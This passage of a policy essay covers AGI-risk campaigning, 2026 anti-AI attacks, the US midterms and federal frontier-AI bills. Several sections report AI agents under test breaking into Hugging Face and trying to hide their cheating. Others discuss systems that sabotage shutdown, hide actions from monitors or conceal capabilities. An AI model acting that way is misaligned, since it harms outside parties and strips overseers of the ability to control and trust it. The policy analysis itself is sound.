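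Campaigners who warn of extinction also can't be proved completely right, because nobody would survive to see it. But they can make smaller predictions that people can check. Campaigners who had predicted something like the break-ins of 2026 gained more credibility from them than those who had predicted only extinction. Giving a probability instead of a date also helps, although "a one in ten chance this century" is harder to turn into a good headline.

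### Violence

Alarm about extinction could also lead a few people to attack AI companies, and the public might then blame everyone who shares their fear. Most people who fear extinction will never hurt anyone, but if one in ten million did, convincing another 100 million people would produce ten attackers.

Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), which summarises a CSIS study, describes two serious attacks that took place in the United States in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Police had reported no arrest by late October.

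Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of the attack, and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was injured and that the federal complaint mentions his writing about "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

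The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. It says that he had no other involvement with the group and that a moderator had warned him about one ambiguous message.

If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive in San Francisco. Nothing suggests it was a motive in Indianapolis. CSIS found no coordinated campaign and no link between the attackers. Threats are much more common than attacks. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*, citing a CNN investigation, says police files describe dozens of threats connected with data centres, very few of which led to violence.

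It is also unclear how much warnings contribute. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that fear causes the support, because people who already distrust society may be more likely to have both. The industry's own statements may also contribute. Experts quoted in Combs's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) think people can become desperate when they hear that disruptive AI is inevitable.

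Wasow's study of black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 is some of the best evidence on how violence affects a cause. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Wasow used rainfall, as in the Tea Party study, to measure the effect of violent protests in 1968. He found that they probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's election. Newspapers covered peaceful protests, especially those that police attacked, as stories about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, they focused on crime and order.

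This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people liked a moderate group more after reading about a radical one that destroyed property. But those participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups, while a voter who sees a burning gate on the news may not know that PauseAI and the attacker disagree about violence. Wasow's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from real elections, but it is about large riots at a time of intense racial conflict. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that such differences call for caution in applying the findings today. One man with a petrol bomb may affect voters much less than those riots did.

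The attacks had no obvious effect on public opinion in 2026. In October, voters were as likely to say AI could endanger humanity as they had been a year earlier, and in November they approved nearly all the local limits on data centres. Altman wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026). Voters might react very differently if an attacker killed someone.

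Most people who become alarmed respond peacefully. After the Hugging Face break-in, PauseAI was getting about 100 new volunteers a week, and it got 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI argues that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful group to join. This argument serves PauseAI's interest in gaining members, but it fits the suspect's history at least as well as the idea that campaigners recruited him.

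### Which objections still hold

The objection that warnings inspire developers was strongest around 2015, when a few rich and capable people could still learn about AGI from a warning and decide to build it. It now applies mainly to governments. The fear that warnings would make the field secretive was reasonable when safety researchers depended on the goodwill of a small field. Many people in that field have since begun to give warnings themselves, though threats of violence could still make them withdraw.

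The other three objections have become more serious as the audience has grown. Parties have more to gain by fighting over an issue that voters care about, more predicted dates will pass, and a larger group of frightened people is likely to include more dangerous ones. But campaigners can no longer avoid these problems by saying nothing. Coxon's warning, the break-ins and the arguments over data centres all reached the public without a campaign. If careful campaigners went quiet, people would hear about AGI mostly from careless ones.

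## The 2026 elections and the bills before Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in the first American election in which AI was a major issue. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have at least half a dozen proposals for regulating frontier AI to consider. This is the best chance so far to see whether public worry can get a national law passed, and whether that law would lower AGI risk.

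### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is the best evidence yet that some voters are willing to change their vote over AI, since there was no clear sign of this in the earlier cases, from California to Britain. But voters can call several issues major factors and still vote for their usual party. The 56 per cent also includes people who like data centres, though probably not many, since NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

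The size of the Democratic victory makes it harder to tell how much AI affected the results. Lau and colleagues report that the party won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and gained six governorships. Dozens of the winners had campaigned against the technology industry, but many of them would have won anyway. If Democrats everywhere did eight percentage points better than in the previous election, a candidate who attacked data centres and also gained eight points probably got no benefit from the attacks. If that candidate gained eleven, the attacks might explain the extra three. To find out, someone would have to compare candidates in similar districts.

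In South Carolina's Senate race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future, the industry-funded network that backed Fiefia's opponent in Utah, supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while other counts put it at about $4.1 million.

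AI and the nickname may have contributed to Graham's defeat, but we can't tell from the result. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas that night. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists only $81,000 of AI money in Kansas, and the money it lists in Texas came from the cryptocurrency industry. Republicans could evidently lose in Republican states even when Democrats had little AI money to attack.

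### Money on both sides

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future runs several super PACs and wants light national rules that override state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money goes to elections.

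Both networks claimed success. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates (85 per cent) won, with two races still undecided. Public First, which wants more regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 per cent) won. We can learn very little from these win rates about what voters think or what the money achieved.

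Leading the Future's win record proves little about whether its spending changed results. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance should expect 42 winners out of 48 even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future did about that well, and Stan, citing WIRED, reports that most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats. Public First's record also proves little, because a group that entered 17 even races would win ten or more of them by luck almost a third of the time.

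A lobby can still benefit from backing a candidate who is certain to win, because the winner may be more willing to listen afterwards. White thinks crypto and AI groups back such candidates partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve their win rates.

White and Sledge seem to disagree about where the money went, partly because they counted different spending. White found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races, and that the side with the money lost nine of the first twelve decided. Sledge, writing a few days before the election, found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Most of White's total is crypto money, including $64 million for a single Senate race in Ohio, while Sledge counted only AI groups. White also combines the two AI networks, so her list of industry defeats includes an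 Alabama Republican who received $960,000 in support from Public First, which favours stricter regulation.

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores's loss was probably Leading the Future's best-known success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

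The $8 million of hostile advertising against Bores mobilised people who wanted AI regulation and embarrassed the network's donors, rather than deterring other legislators from writing AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million but backed out of giving the same amount again after many of his company's employees objected. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

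Two other politicians who had written state AI laws won seats in the House with Public First's support. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent a district so Democratic that his victory is weak evidence of national opinion. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, had a harder race and unseated a Republican, Gabe Evans. Public First and another super PAC spent about $1.6 million to help Rutinel, who also benefited from a good year for Democrats.

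Whatever the reasons for their victories, both men can now write federal law. Wiener also knows from experience which parts of a safety bill companies try to remove.

Some of the winners Leading the Future supported may disappoint it. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. Jacquez has an interest in promoting that view, but a senator who believes Graham lost her seat because of AI will vote more cautiously, even if that belief is wrong.

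### The proposals

Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The 2026 texts will therefore probably change, but they show what legislators have ready.

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) the same day. The Sanders-Casar proposal, which had very different results in two polls, is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Crowell & Moring also describe Senator Maria Cantwell's framework and the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna was planning in November.

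In the table, a dash means that published descriptions leave the point open.

| Proposal | What it requires | When the government can act | Who enforces it | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety plans, yearly audits and incident reports; continuing outside assessment of the largest developers | When developing, using or releasing a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
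| Trahan's reported rewrite | The same, with more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | – | – | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI until a regulator has set rules | When someone breaks the ban or the pause | A new cabinet-level agency | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut systems down; incident reports within 15 days | After a serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Leaves state AI laws in place |
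| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | When someone deploys an unauthorised system or disables safeguards | Criminal prosecutors | – |
| Cantwell's framework | Prompt reports of lost control, dangerous hacking abilities, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement | – | – | – |

Anthropic has also published a proposal for a federal law, which includes the pooled or government funding for evaluators described earlier. The FRONTIER Act lets developers hire their own auditors. It forbids them to tie the fee for a yearly audit to its result, but the Gujarat experiment suggests this isn't enough to keep auditors honest.

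The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws has no end date, so a "Frontier AI Act" that overrides them for three years would have to be a different bill or draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the state laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to replace: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal law. But states couldn't make stricter rules on the subjects it covers.

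For now, the federal bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace, because it would let an official suspend the training of a model and none of the state laws do. Replacing the state laws could look worse in a few years if Congress never updated the federal law and the states could no longer update their own.

### The FRONTIER Act and AGI risk

The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer that has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas some AI rules apply only once a company sells something. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development, its use inside the company, or its release. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Covering models this early suits AGI risk, which can arise before release.

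If the bill had been law during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had lost control of a model. It is less certain that the Secretary could have used the emergency power to suspend OpenAI's agents. The Secretary would have had to find that the agents posed a catastrophic risk, which the bill limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

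The bill doesn't require approval before release, so a dangerous model could still reach the public. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor who reports at least every six months. If the assessor recommended a correction, the developer would have to say in writing what it planned to do. The bill itself doesn't fine developers for rejecting the advice, though later regulations might. An assessor who thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then do nothing.

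The test that assessors apply also allows a great deal of risk if a model's expected benefits are very large. They must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for those benefits to outweigh the model's catastrophic risk. In one version of Jones's calculation, people should accept a 29 per cent chance of extinction in return for fast growth and a halved death rate. An assessor probably wouldn't approve a risk that high, but the definition would permit it. Congress could fix this by setting a maximum risk that applies however large the expected benefits are.

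The bill's definitions are easy to enforce, because a developer knows how much computing it used and how much it spent. But they could miss the developers that matter. An official may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. The rules on safety plans and yearly audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product would be exempt from them, even if it planned to build superintelligence before selling anything. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders.

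The assessments would also start slowly. If the bill became law in July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until January 2028 to write the rules for licensing assessors. Once the first assessor was licensed, developers would have up to a year to hire one. The first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029, whereas the emergency power has no such delay.

That power matters to people who fear government abuse as well as to those who fear AI. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until a final order replaced it. The company could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the official who conducted it. The government could therefore repeat its nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models without a judge reviewing its reasons.

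But the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Every final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. An administration could claim another reason for acting, such as trade policy, but companies would have more protection than they had in 2026.

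### A kill switch for systems on sale

The AI Kill Switch Act would bring back a part of SB 1047 that later state laws left out. Companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Anyone who defied a government order to do so could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The government could give such an order only after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The list suits AGI risk well because most of these incidents could happen before anyone is hurt. FRONTIER Act orders require a forecast of disaster, which is harder to prove but lets the government act before an incident.

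The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense when researchers provoke a model into misbehaving to see what it does. But OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could have argued that the exclusion covered the break-in. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might have won. Legislators could close this gap by adding one sentence saying that the exclusion doesn't apply when a test affects outsiders.

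The bill also applies only to companies that sell access to a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept its best system for its own research, and sold nothing else, would be exempt. For a company that does qualify, the text is ambiguous about whether unreleased models are covered. Even a perfect shutdown switch would work only on computers the company controls. If a system had copied itself elsewhere, shutting down the company's servers would not stop the copy.

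### Would the ban cover today's models?

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would stop dangerous work earlier than the other two bills would. It would ban development as well as release, although deciding what the ban covers is difficult. A new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

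GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in the autumn of 2026, is a good one on which to try their definition.

The sponsors' summary gives two definitions of superintelligence, either of which is enough. The first covers any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, which should far exceed human performance. The definition also doesn't specify which humans to use for comparison. If the comparison is with an average adult at translating letters, summarising contracts and solving equations, Astra almost certainly qualifies, and so do many older models. The agency, which would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence" according to the summary, would then have to destroy products that companies already sell. If the comparison is with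 the best expert in every field, Astra may well be legal.

The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is much closer to what people mean by AGI risk, but nobody can safely test for it directly. Evaluators could test for some of the necessary abilities, such as hacking, deception and self-copying, but would then have to judge how many of them are enough to meet the definition. Astra's makers would say it falls well short, but the makers of a far more capable system would probably say the same, and might sincerely believe it if the system hid what it could do.

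Crowell & Moring give a third account of the definition, in which the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Current systems already have the first two abilities. The Associated Press reports that frontier models write their developers' internal code, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that those agents also tried to hide their cheating, which isn't the same as resisting a shutdown.

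If any one of these abilities is enough, the ban covers models people are using now. If a system must have all of them, a developer could comply by making sure the system's off switch works. Requiring a working off switch would be useful, but it is far less than a ban on superintelligence.

The temporary pause might matter more than the ban, because it would stop advanced development without anyone having to prove that a system is superintelligent. Once the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, the pause would end and the law would work like licensing. Its effect on AGI risk would then depend on how well the agency could judge a model. Khanna's proposal has a similar problem, because it depends on whether a model is "capable of" recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI to write code for the next model, so the law would have to specify how much human involvement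 makes that acceptable.

### Sixty senators and one president

Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. That looks possible, since several Republican senators have proposed AI rules. But Donald Trump will be president until January 2029, and he has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten presidential vetoes.

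Congress could get around this in two ways. It could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill, as supporters of preemption tried to do in 2025. Or it could offer him something in exchange. He and many AI companies want a single national standard, so preemption is the most valuable thing that supporters of binding rules can offer. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would make that trade. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes a Democratic co-sponsor, Scott Peters, praising the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

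Trahan's rewrite makes the trade less attractive to companies. If federal law overrides only weaker state laws, they get new federal rules and still have to follow the strictest state's. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If Democrats win the House, she may not need him, but she will need Republicans in the Senate. Groups that fought for the state laws will oppose a permanent override, while Trump has little reason to sign a bill without one.

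Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats could bring their proposals closer to the White House's March framework. That might produce a law, but the framework's main aims include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and respecting copyright. A compromise limited to those aims would do almost nothing to reduce AGI risk.

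A law could also pass and then do little. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would choose the official who writes the safety rules and licenses the assessors. In 2027 that Secretary would work for a president who prefers to let companies police themselves. Congress could reduce this risk by writing more of the requirements into the law itself, but detailed requirements go out of date quickly and need more agreement to pass.

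Democrats also have to decide who will write the bill. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not said what he wanted. A single committee might develop more expertise, but companies could also focus their lobbying on it.

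Congress may restrict chip exports before it regulates AI models. A scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led both parties to demand tighter export controls, and their House leaders supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Such a law would place no safety duties on American developers, but it could widen their lead over China and so weaken one argument against regulating them.

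More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier. She credited public engagement and the state laws, which give companies a reason to prefer federal rules. A law on audits and incident reports therefore looks possible before 2029, if Democrats accept some preemption. A pause or a ban looks very unlikely while Trump is president.

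### Another freeze campaign

At the start of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write a good law. But Congress would have to pass the pause first. Like a law on audits, a pause would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and the companies would fight it much harder.

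The campaign could have an effect even if no pause is passed. Like Pallone's threat of a data-centre moratorium, it could make companies more willing to accept a milder law, in this case compulsory audits. It could also influence what Trump asks for in his talks with China, as the original movement may have influenced Reagan. Aroneanu expects support for unrestricted development to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken. In December, though, Trump and several of his allies still said that American AI development had to keep accelerating.
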